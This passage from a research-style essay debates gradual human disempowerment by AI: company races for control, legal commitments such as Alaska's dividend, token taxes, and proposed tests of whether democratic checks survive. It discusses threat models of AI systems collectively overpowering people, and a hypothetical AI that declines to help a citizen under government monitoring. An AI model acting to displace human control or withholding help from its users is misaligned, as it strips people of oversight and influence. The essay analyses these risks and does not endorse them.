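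That is reassuring for people who start with a large share. But a delegate bargaining for someone without capital or useful work has little to offer and nothing to withhold, much like a union negotiator whose members can't strike. The delegate could still help its client claim benefits, find allies or vote more shrewdly. In the model, this help mostly raises k, the strength of people's reaction, while s still depends on what the client has left.

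Advice also works only on people who want it. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world when he was president of Venezuela, and one commenter thought that all of them would have warned him against price controls. A similar leader might ignore the same advice from an AI. A religious movement that heard an AI was talking people out of their faith would switch to a different one. People could also ask questions that miss the point. An official who asks about the standard procedure, or how to avoid embarrassment, may get an excellent answer and still do something disastrous.

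Governments might also restrict the most useful advice, as Duvenaud fears. In an example from Kulveit's side of the debate, an AI correctly tells a citizen that keeping any influence would require a massive reform of the state, then declines to help because other AI systems are checking its answers for the government. Companies may also train AI mainly for profitable tasks that are easy to test, so it might be much better at accounting than at noticing a slow shift of power.

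### If every AI did what its user wanted

According to a comment on Mowshowitz's essay, the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger think gradual disempowerment is a problem but not, by itself, an existential threat, meaning one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The main argument for this position is that solving alignment for individual users would be enough, provided that aligned AI cost little more than unaligned AI.

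Some people could keep control just by acting in their own interest, without being public-spirited or coordinating with anyone. Shareholders and ministers don't want to end up dead or ignored. If a company's board were considering a structure that would leave its members powerless, they would ask their AI about it, and it would advise them against it. If a few organizations went wrong anyway, the others could use the courts against them. People could leave nearly every other decision to AI and still decide who gets to spend the profits, which matters most.

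Mowshowitz disagrees strongly. He expects people to keep handing over power even if each AI is aligned with its user, and he thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive that for long. Kulveit's reply is about whose wishes an institution's AI would follow. He thinks presidents and chief executives already serve their institutions about as much as they direct them. If a government's AI systems follow the government as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions that none of them made. If the systems follow the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and the public would fight. Kulveit's critic asked why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

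Another of the paper's authors imagined a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want it to value world peace and others want it to value national interests. It gets a confused mix of both, factions keep editing its instructions, and it ends up serving the growth of one power structure while everyone else stays marginalized. Nobody in this story has failed at the technical task of making AI follow instructions. But some people presumably run that power structure, so the story is better evidence that power could become concentrated than that everyone could lose it.

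The two sides also disagree about how much a company must give up to stay in control of its AI. A skeptic compared two AI companies, A and B. A wants only to maximize the power of its AI systems and their successors, while B wants its own people to remain in charge. Either may be up to three months ahead, with every lead in that range equally likely, and the winner takes everything. If alignment is solved, B gives up almost nothing by keeping control, so it wins about half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B spends an extra month on safety and is still ahead in a third of cases. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B's people end up in charge in one in six cases.

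The calculation assumes that the delay sets B back only once. One of the paper's authors expects the setback to recur, because even an aligned system is risky to trust until someone has checked it thoroughly, and thorough checks would continue to take a lot of resources. A group that gives up a fifth of its resources once still has 80 percent as much as its rival decades later, if both grow equally fast. One that falls behind by 5 percent every year has 60 percent as much after ten years and 8 percent after fifty. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to reality, and this may be the most important technical uncertainty in the debate.

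Even a favorable answer wouldn't ensure that ordinary people are protected. The skeptic who made the calculation said the typical person shouldn't find the argument reassuring, because it shows only that some people could keep control and could cheaply support everyone else if they chose to.

### A majority that cares enough

Laws are the only protection on the list aimed directly at concentrated power, because a majority can use them to restrict owners against their will. A majority can tax capital, forbid certain uses of AI or give everyone shares in it.

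One commenter pointed out that even a large majority in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a particular company switch off a particular data center, since companies have legal rights and procedures take time. The commenter added that democracies had this limit long before AI. The same procedures might protect unemployed people from a hostile government, so weakening those procedures to speed up regulation would carry its own risk.

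A majority also has to care more about AI than about other issues. Few American voters did in 2026, but most of them had jobs. If most people lived on a public income, they might defend it as firmly as American pensioners defend Social Security. In this respect, mass unemployment could make the check stronger. Courts, police and soldiers, or whatever had replaced them, would still have to enforce the resulting laws.

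AI could also change what the majority wants. Kulveit argues that culture largely forms people's preferences as well as satisfying them, so whoever produces most of the culture has power over the people who consume it. He argues that wealth doesn't protect people from this, because he thinks anonymous accounts run by people with hardly any money have influenced Elon Musk's opinions. A skeptic replied that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because no royalist was as witty. AI could make such wit abundant, so even if groups that favored human control paid for only 1 percent of what AI produced, their work might still be about as engaging as the other 99 percent, and people could choose the message they preferred. This argument seems right about entertainment that people choose deliberately, but less clearly right about feeds that an AI company selects for them.

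### Would a peaceful decline be bad?

Barnett questions whether people should try to prevent their own decline. The British aristocracy lost much of its relative power through industrialization, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, and most other people eventually lived much better. He thinks that as AI systems gained power, people could likewise become richer by trading with them and living off property as retired people do. He also argues that if AI systems have interests that matter morally, they should be free to pursue their own goals peacefully and lawfully, as children are when they grow up.

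*The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* describes a similar future in which people and AI systems share power and both benefit. A comment on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* adds that the eighteenth-century aristocracy could in theory have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution to keep its position, though few people today would wish it had succeeded.

This argument depends heavily on what AI systems are like. 80,000 Hours warns that systems with no conscious experience could gradually replace people, leaving nobody to enjoy the future that people had given up. The argument also depends on the decline remaining peaceful. Turner asked Barnett whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have established a legal system that kept people out of their habitats. Barnett had already answered a similar worry with an argument like Cowen's, that the law protects individuals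 even though the rest of society could easily overpower them.

Chimpanzees never shared a legal system with people, so Turner's comparison may be too bleak. But the law protects helpless individuals today partly because everyone else needs the same protection, and AI systems that were collectively much stronger than people might not need it. Barnett's peaceful decline would require property law to keep working for owners who could no longer defend it, so he too is relying on a large surviving share.

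## Can people secure their position in law before their leverage goes?

If people are going to lose leverage, they could use what they have now to win laws that protect them later. A law stays in force until somebody changes it, whereas a strike puts pressure on an employer only while it lasts. Once a law passes, its supporters don't have to keep up the pressure, and its opponents need a majority to repeal it.

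Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act in 1938, during a decade of mass strikes. The act still requires most American employers to pay hourly workers extra after 40 hours a week, although few private-sector workers now belong to a union. That rule stays in force without further action by Congress, but the act's minimum wage is set in dollars and loses value to inflation unless Congress raises it. Congress last did so in 2009, and the minimum wage has since lost about a third of its value.

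### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when someone makes a promise they will later have reason to break, to people who will then be unable to punish them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, nineteenth-century elites faced this problem when they offered the poor money instead of the vote, because the threat of revolution came and went. If AI removes that threat, it might never return.

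Suppose a government promises its citizens an income that costs it $100 billion a year. If it broke the promise today, strikes would cost it $150 billion a year, and lawsuits and lost elections would do harm that it values at $60 billion, so it keeps paying. Once AI can do the strikers' work, only the $60 billion is left, and a government that weighs only these costs stops paying. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect that a state will lose less by rolling back civil liberties when the average citizen contributes little to it.

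In this example, the promise holds only if breaking it would still cost more than $100 billion after strikes have lost their force. In the earlier model, such a law raises the surviving share, s, only if its enforcement doesn't depend on the leverage people are losing.

### What makes a promise costly to break

A constitution can make a promise harder to break because changing it usually takes more than a simple majority. In 2013 Illinois cut its public employees' pensions to reduce an enormous shortfall. The state constitution forbids reducing these pensions, and in 2015 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck down the cuts. Social Security has no such protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers don't own their future benefits, so Congress may reduce them, and pensioners rely on their numbers and votes to prevent cuts.

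Constitutions and courts can't do much if officials ignore them. Black Southerners, for example, lost the vote while the Fifteenth Amendment was still in force. Under a treaty, foreign governments can punish a breach even if citizens can't. But a treaty against replacing people with AI would have an unusual weakness, because every government that signed it might want to break it for the same reason.

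People can also ask for property now instead of payments later. Alaska Natives did this while they had temporary leverage. After companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, unsettled Native land claims stood in the way of a pipeline, so the oil industry and the state wanted a settlement. Under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971, new corporations owned by Native shareholders received about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. The act barred shareholders from selling their shares for twenty years, and Congress later extended the ban but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

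The pipeline opened in 1977, and the corporations still exist. The same act ended Native hunting and fishing claims, and Congress expected federal and state officials to protect Native hunting and fishing instead. They did this so poorly that Congress had to legislate again in 1980. The property Alaska Natives received has lasted better than the protection Congress expected officials to provide, though they still depend on courts to protect that property.

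### Alaska's dividend

Alaska also pays nearly all its residents a yearly share of its invested oil money, whether or not they work. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest this principal but can't spend it. The fund was worth $83 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

An ordinary law governs the dividend. Officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21 percent of the total, set aside half of that for dividends and divide it by the number of eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of those years, $2.1 billion would go to dividends, or $3,360 each for 625,000 people.

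The state followed this rule from 1982 until 2015. By 2016 oil prices had collapsed and Alaska had a large deficit. The legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed all but $695.65 million. The Associated Press (2017) reported that he called the veto by far his hardest decision as governor, but said it was necessary for any dividends to be paid in the future.

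The table gives the payment per person, in dollars. The figures come from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Those for the last two years come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) and the division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The payments for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include extra money for energy costs.

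| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,072 | 1,022 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 1,606 | 992 | 1,114 | 3,284 | 1,312 | 1,702 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever when adjusted for inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). The old formula would have paid about $3,800 that year, according to Fortune. Alaskans received about half the formula amount in 2016 and about a quarter of it in 2025.

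State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued over the 2016 veto. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently reserve the fund's income for dividends, exempt from the yearly budget and the governor's veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Justice Winfree wrote that the amendment reserves money going into the fund, not income coming out of it, and found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant it to do more. Without another amendment, he wrote, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

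Lawmakers had approved the money separately every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this question. So the dividend had been open to a veto for 34 years, and it seemed secure because no governor had cut it. The formula is still law, but the state has not followed it since 2015, the Juneau Empire reported when senators proposed replacing it.

The yearly budget also favors cuts. A governor may reduce the dividend but can't increase it, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026), and overriding that veto takes three quarters of the legislature. Alaskans get no dividend unless lawmakers approve one each year, whereas an overtime law protects workers until Congress acts against it.

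### How Alaskans responded

Alaskans had defended the dividend successfully before. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government, and politicians backed off. After the 2016 cut, Walker dropped his reelection campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and repayment of what people had lost. He served two terms, but he couldn't get the legislature, which Alaskans also elected, to pay what he had promised.

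Many lawmakers preferred to spend the money on services. The fund now pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). In April 2026 the state House considered a dividend of roughly $3,800, which would have required taking nearly $1.5 billion out of savings. One Republican who voted against it said the state couldn't afford the payment. The House chose $1,500 and more money for schools instead, as KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports. The final dividend was less than $1,500.

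Voters do seem to affect the size of the dividend. It averaged about $2,060 in the election years 2022, 2024 and 2026, and about $1,140 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. But high oil prices also gave lawmakers more to spend in 2022 and 2026.

Some dividend supporters hoped to put the payment into the constitution through a convention, but about 70 percent of voters rejected holding one in 2022. Many of those voters feared what else a convention might change, so the result wasn't a vote against the dividend. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the 2026 election for governor on affordability and school funding, with Walker's endorsement, according to Boston 25 News' *Kreiss-Tomkins becomes first Democrat since 1998 elected governor in Alaska*. His win is also weak evidence of how voters felt about the dividend.

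Alaska offers mixed evidence about income that doesn't depend on work. More than 600,000 people have kept receiving the state's dividend, and no legislature has dared to abolish it. The fund's principal, which the constitution protects, is intact, but the dividend is protected only by an ordinary law and shrank once the state needed the money. Alaska's constitution also forbids the state to reduce pensions that its employees have already earned, so Alaskans have a stronger claim to a public pension than to the dividend.

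The people who lost money still had votes, most had jobs, and many used the schools that the money helped pay for. This was a democracy choosing between public purposes, not an elite cheating people who had become powerless. A government that didn't need its people would have fewer reasons to hold back, which makes the case more worrying as a precedent for a basic income paid out of a yearly budget. Kulveit and colleagues' warning that redistribution makes people depend on the state also applies here. Alaska halved a payment to everyone with one veto, and a household living on that payment alone would have lost half its income.

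### Taxing AI early

Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. With a token tax of 10 percent, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also receive money. The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens.

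Governments will probably want such a tax even if voters are weak, because they will need the revenue. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of the economy:

(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. With ε at an illustrative 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of the economy when labor earns 60 percent of income, 26 percent when it earns 30 percent, and under 10 percent when it earns 10 percent. When labor earns that little, a government has to tax something else. People therefore need early legislation less to get AI taxed than to ensure that they receive the money, which a token tax alone doesn't do.

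The tax may also raise less as people's incomes fall, because the revenue would depend on what consumers could afford to buy. Irwin and colleagues would tax only sales to final customers, exempting AI that one business sells to another so as not to discourage investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with a purchased AI system would apparently pay nothing directly. The proposal is meant for a period in which people earn much less from work but still do most of the consuming, and it doesn't cover a later economy in which AI does most of the consuming too.

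Enforcement is another difficulty. A company could underreport its tokens, and auditors can't yet reliably check the count without access to the company's internal systems. A firm could also avoid the count by running a freely available model on its own machines. Powerful countries might retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries acting together could resist this better than one alone.

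They say the tax could start only once AI was transforming economic growth, to protect innovation. That would let legislators act early without harming a young industry, but it has a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. Until the tax starts, people receive no income from it that they would want to defend if the industry asked for repeal. A small tax that paid everyone something from the first year would give millions of people a reason to defend it while they still had leverage.

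### Shares in AI

Governments could also give the public a stake in AI companies. If a state fund holds the stake, as in Alaska or Norway, the public relies on politicians to pay out the income. Alaska's fund holds about $112,000 per resident, but it has recently paid most residents little more than $1,000 a year after the government took its share. A fund of the same size per person for the whole United States would need about $38 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

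If each person held shares directly, officials would have to take property from millions of owners instead of cutting a budget. Courts usually resist taking property more strongly than budget cuts. But people who need cash may sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply or put them into investment funds that failed, and within a few years a small group controlled much of Russian industry. The Alaska Native corporations avoided this by restricting sales of their shares.

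Shares that carry votes would protect people better than shares that only pay dividends, because voting shareholders can replace managers who ignore them. But both kinds of share depend on someone enforcing property law. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Stiglitz on the possibility that people could become too weak to preserve their property rights. If everyone owned shares, a theft would affect everyone at once, which would help people see it and object together, but their objection might still have no effect.

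### Jobs that the law reserves for people

A law could require employers to keep people in certain roles, but some of these requirements would mainly preserve jobs. When American railroads replaced steam engines with diesels, unions kept firemen on board for years, although diesels had no fire to tend. The railroads complained of paying for unnecessary work, and after Congress imposed arbitration in 1963, the arbitrators let them eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines. As AI improves, keeping a person in such a job will cost more compared with using AI, and fewer customers will see why they should pay for it.

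Other roles give a person the power to refuse. A law might require a human judge to approve a prison sentence or a human officer to authorize force. These roles could still protect people who had no economic leverage, because the protection comes from someone being able to say no. But the person needs enough time and independence to use that power. An official who has to approve 1,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

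The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes duties of this kind. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people. Most of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

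When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and that some countries had not appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce the burden on European business, and dozens of chief executives had asked for a two-year pause that summer. The missing standards were a real problem. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The duties remain law, but companies have now seen that deadlines can be postponed, which gives them a reason to ask again before the next one.

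In February 2026 Anthropic unilaterally replaced its safety policy and dropped a pledge, in place since 2023, to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In place of the pledge, it now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports.

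That reason may be sound, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge. No outside party had a right to enforce the pledge. The European delay at least needed approval from the Parliament and the member governments, which took eight months.

Both commitments weakened under ordinary pressures, such as competition and unfinished preparation, not because workers had lost leverage. European employers still needed staff, and Anthropic still needed its engineers. The same pressures would remain if people's leverage fell. Both commitments also weakened before they had forced anyone to give up much, when few outsiders could point to something they already had and were about to lose. A token tax designed to start only once AI had transformed the economy would be vulnerable in the same way.

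## What evidence would decide between the worried and the skeptical view?

Evidence favors one view only if it is more likely under that view than under the other. The delay to the EU's AI Act therefore does little to settle the dispute. People who think the checks are weakening would expect companies to get rules postponed, but so would skeptics who have watched governments regulate other new industries.

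Suppose someone starts at even odds between the two views. They think the backlash against AI has a 90 percent chance of growing over the next five years if the worried view is right, and an 80 percent chance if the skeptical view is right, perhaps because skeptics expect fewer layoffs. If the backlash grows, the probability that the worried view is right rises only from 50 percent to 90 / (90 + 80), or 53 percent. A finding with a 60 percent chance on the worried view and a 20 percent chance on the skeptical view would instead raise it from 50 percent to 60 / (60 + 20), or 75 percent.

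The table adds a dramatic event to these two. All the probabilities are invented, and the last column averages over the cases where the finding does and doesn't turn up.

| Finding | Chance on worried view | Chance on skeptical view | Belief in worried view if it happens | Belief if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backlash grows | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% | 5 points |
| Policy follows opinion less where AI has displaced more workers | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% | 20 points |
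| A rich democracy uses autonomous weapons on protesters | 2% | 0.1% | 95% | just under 50% | 1 point |

Autonomous weapons in the streets would nearly settle the question, but they are so unlikely in the near future that we would learn almost nothing by waiting for them. Several moderately informative findings would be more useful. Three independent findings like the one in the middle row would move someone from even odds to 96 percent. In practice the findings would not be fully independent, since one deep recession could weaken strikes, shrink budgets and make governments less responsive all at once.

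### Which questions move forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict important events, has tried to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI. For its study *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They drew 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100.

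One of the most informative questions was about "administrative disempowerment". It resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do at least one of the following:

- freeze assets that affect at least 1 percent of the population or 0.5 percent of GDP for over a year
- stop at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3 percent of residents for three months
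- limit internet access for more than 10 percent of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5 percent of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year

On average, the answer would be 3.55 percent as informative as learning for certain whether the extinction would happen, the second-highest score among the questions the researchers compared. The forecasting website Metaculus hosts a version of the question, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, where 16 forecasters put the chance at 7.9 percent.

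This question is less useful for the dispute over checks. People could lose most of their influence while they still voted, traveled and browsed the internet, so a "no" in 2030 would surprise few people on either side. A "yes" would also be ambiguous. The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely after such an event, but a reader of the study pointed out that it might also prompt the public and politicians to act. Whether they acted, and whether their actions worked, would be better evidence about the checks than the event itself.

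For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions whose answers would bring their views closer. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found resolves in 2030 and would close the gap by only about 5 percent. AI's near-term economic effects turned out to be a weak test of the two views.

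The forecasts covered catastrophes of every kind, including sudden ones, so the result doesn't apply directly here. But it is a reason to doubt that next year's unemployment figures will persuade anyone. Job losses would show that people are losing economic leverage, which many skeptics already expect. The dispute is mostly about what happens to the checks afterward.

### Can anyone measure human influence?

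Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they would track labor's share of income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they would track the share of the most popular content that AI creates and how common close relationships between people and AI have become. For the state, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces, how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

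Most of these measures show how much AI does rather than how much influence people have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection to many such proposals. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may have become less powerful or much more powerful, and the share of code that AI writes is the same either way. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI and testing whether human overseers rubber-stamp its decisions.

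Duvenaud told Wiblin in 2025 that Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Position* and runs Metaculus, was working with others on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" to track how much influence people were losing, which Duvenaud called a very hard problem. To find out whether a group can get what it wants, researchers have to define what the group wants and work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else. If a government bans a product that most voters dislike, the voters influenced the ban only if the government would have acted differently had they liked the product. No index under that name seems to have appeared since.

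Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organization RAND, propose measures based on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

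In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can carry a decision, which makes ten possible minimal coalitions. If AI systems replace two of the people, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If AI systems replace a third person, the AI systems have a majority on their own, and the remaining two people need the support of at least one of them to decide anything. Someone who tracked only the size of the minimal coalitions would miss this change, because the size stays at three.

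The measure can also miss AI that has no vote but chooses which options the committee sees, a danger that Moon and Boudreaux discuss separately. If researchers apply it only to official votes, they will measure formal power rather than actual influence. Black Southerners had the legal right to vote for decades while officials kept them from using it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general problem that formal authority could persist after effective influence is gone. The paper represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but only as conceptual shorthand, and gives no way to measure it.

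*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets four requirements for a measure of one person's power. The measure should not depend on a guess about what people are likely to want, should count the ability to steer events rather than good luck, should have a meaningful zero and one, and should allow a calculation of how much power someone has lost. A well-known measure that Alex Turner and colleagues proposed in 2021 fails the first two. Someone who received every luxury whatever they did would score high on it without steering anything. The same would be largely true of people on a generous basic income in a society they couldn't influence.

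For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index with four parts: who produces culture, who selects it, how much time people spend with other people instead of AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. If music and news counted equally, and AI made 60 percent of the music and 20 percent of the news, the production score would be 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. This score has the same weakness as other measures of AI use, since a composer might use AI to get exactly the sound she wanted. The selection score comes closer to measuring influence, because it counts a decision about what to show people as human only if someone has the authority to override the algorithm and does so often enough.

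Forecasters have done the most work on the labor market. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects predictions about jobs and wages, including some for a future in which AI makes no further progress, which helps to separate AI's effect from other factors. Each forecast draws on few people, with a median of 27 forecasters per question in October 2026. The forecasts estimate how fast D, the loss of leverage in the earlier model, will rise, but they don't address s, the surviving share of the checks' strength.

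### Does policy follow what people want?

Even without AI, researchers have argued for years over how to measure democratic influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they used a survey to see how many people at different incomes supported it, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years. When they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and interest groups, the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect, which newspapers reported as showing that America was an oligarchy.

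Critics reanalyzed the data Gilens and Page used. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of middle earners, because the effects of such similar opinions are hard to separate. He also noted that their model explains only a small part of why some proposals pass and others don't.

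Gilens argued in his earlier book *Affluence and Influence* (2012) that ordinary Americans often get what they want because the affluent happen to want it too. If a government always did what the rich wanted, and the middle class agreed with the rich on 90 percent of proposals, the middle class would get its way 90 percent of the time without having any influence. If AI then enriched owners and displaced workers until the rich and the middle class agreed on only 60 percent of proposals, the middle class's success rate would fall to 60 percent, even though its influence had been zero all along.

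A study that counted only how often the majority won would record a collapse in democracy. People would be much worse off, but AI would have revealed that they already had little power. Researchers therefore need to ask rich and poor people separately what they want and focus on the issues where they disagree.

State governments offer more comparisons than one national government. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) found that 39 policies across the American states matched majority opinion only about half the time. Caughey and Warshaw (2018), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, followed the states from 1936 to 2014. States whose residents became more liberal later adopted more liberal policies, and this responsiveness grew over the period. But policy responded through small changes over many years, so a fall in responsiveness could take just as long to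 detect.

### Six tests

The table lists six tests that researchers could run while most people still have jobs. Its dates are rough guesses at when the results could be worth reading.

| Test and measure | Worried view predicts | Skeptical view predicts | Data | Main confounder | Earliest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strikes:** share of main demands won, in occupations more and less exposed to AI | Strikers win less in exposed occupations | Little difference | Labor Action Tracker, union contracts | Unions that expect to lose don't strike | 2030 |
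| **Policy and opinion:** how much more often governments adopt popular proposals than unpopular ones | The difference shrinks where AI has displaced more workers | It stays the same | City surveys, council records | Places that lose jobs also lose revenue | 2033 |
| **Revenue:** public services and civil liberties as taxes shift from wages to capital | Both get worse | Both hold steady or improve | OECD tax statistics, V-Dem ratings | Aging populations, recessions, growth | Mid-2030s |
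| **AI rules:** time from adoption to the first delay, exemption or cut in penalties | It gets shorter as displacement grows | It stays about the same as for other new rules | Legislative records | Early rules contain mistakes | 2030 |
| **Organizing tools:** citizens' success when both sides have AI | It falls or doesn't change | It rises | A randomized trial in local disputes | Real opponents can buy better tools | 2028 |
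| **Human approval:** share of planted errors that overseers catch | It falls as people rely more on AI | It holds if overseers have time and independence | Trials in agencies and firms | Planted errors may be too easy | 2028 |

The strike test is the most direct, but it would separate the two views only weakly, because many skeptics accept that strikes will lose force and expect votes, property or law to protect people instead. If a decline in the force of strikes were 80 percent likely under the worried view and 60 percent likely under the skeptical one, observing it would raise the probability of the worried view from 50 percent to only 57 percent. There are also few strikes to study. The Labor Action Tracker, a project at Cornell University and the University of Illinois, recorded about 360 American work stoppages in 2024, and office workers, whose jobs AI affects most, rarely strike.

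A test based on government revenue could mislead, because AI could make a country so rich that spending on schools and hospitals rises even while citizens lose influence. Researchers would learn more from seeing which spending a government cuts first when money is short. They should also look at laws on protest, because if Duvenaud is right about a crackdown on activists, governments might restrict the right to assemble well before they cut benefits.

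The number of delayed AI rules means little without a comparison. In 2025 the EU also postponed its rules on deforestation and on companies' sustainability reports, and workers' loss of leverage to AI explains neither delay. Besides frequent delays, the worried view predicts that the same kind of rule will last for a shorter time as people's work becomes less important.

The trial of organizing tools needs four groups of local disputes, such as tenants against a landlord. In one group neither side gets an AI assistant, in two groups only one side does, and in the last group both do. Suppose tenants win 40 percent of the time when nobody has AI, 55 percent when only they have it, and 45 percent when both sides do. The tool would then raise the tenants' win rate by 5 points when both sides have it, but a trial that equipped only tenants would overstate the gain as 15 points.

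Even if everyone had equally good AI tools, money could still decide who wins. Landlords with the same AI as their tenants, for example, would still have better lawyers. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* observes that the AI industry is already turning its economic interest into political influence in an ordinary way, through people who spend on politics for their own reasons.

Agencies could cheaply start planting errors now to test whether overseers catch them. According to a reply to the post on measuring disempowerment, such tests would mostly find the failures their designers expected. An official may also spot an error and still let it through because reporting it is slow or exposes the agency to a lawsuit. So researchers would have to follow each planted error until someone corrected it, not just until someone noticed it.

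### One test in detail

The test of policy and opinion is probably the most useful of the six, because the two views differ clearly on whether votes keep their influence. American cities are a good place to run it because there are hundreds of them, their economies differ, and their councils make decisions that residents can easily understand. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2014) found in *Representation in Municipal Government* that liberal cities tend to have more liberal policies than conservative cities do, so there is some responsiveness that could decline.

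To form comparison groups, researchers would rank cities by how many residents worked in 2019 in jobs that AI can now do, such as customer service and bookkeeping. They would pair each highly exposed city with a less exposed one of similar size, income, education and party loyalty. They would use the 2019 figures rather than later job losses because a city's own politics may affect how many jobs it loses. They would then check that the exposed cities had lost more jobs, since otherwise the study could not test either view.

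**Outcome.** In 2027 the researchers would draw up 20 inexpensive proposals that any council could adopt. Large employers would oppose half of them, such as a rule that a person must review every automated dismissal by a city contractor, and would be indifferent to the rest, such as longer library hours. Surveys in each city would show which proposals most residents favored, with separate figures for richer and poorer residents. Two years later the researchers would record which proposals each council had adopted. They would repeat the process with a new list from 2031 to 2033.

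Suppose councils at first adopt 30 percent of the proposals that most residents favor and 10 percent of those that most oppose. The 20-point gap measures responsiveness. If the worried view is right, the gap will narrow in the exposed cities, say to 10 points, but if the skeptical view is right, it will stay near 20 in both groups.

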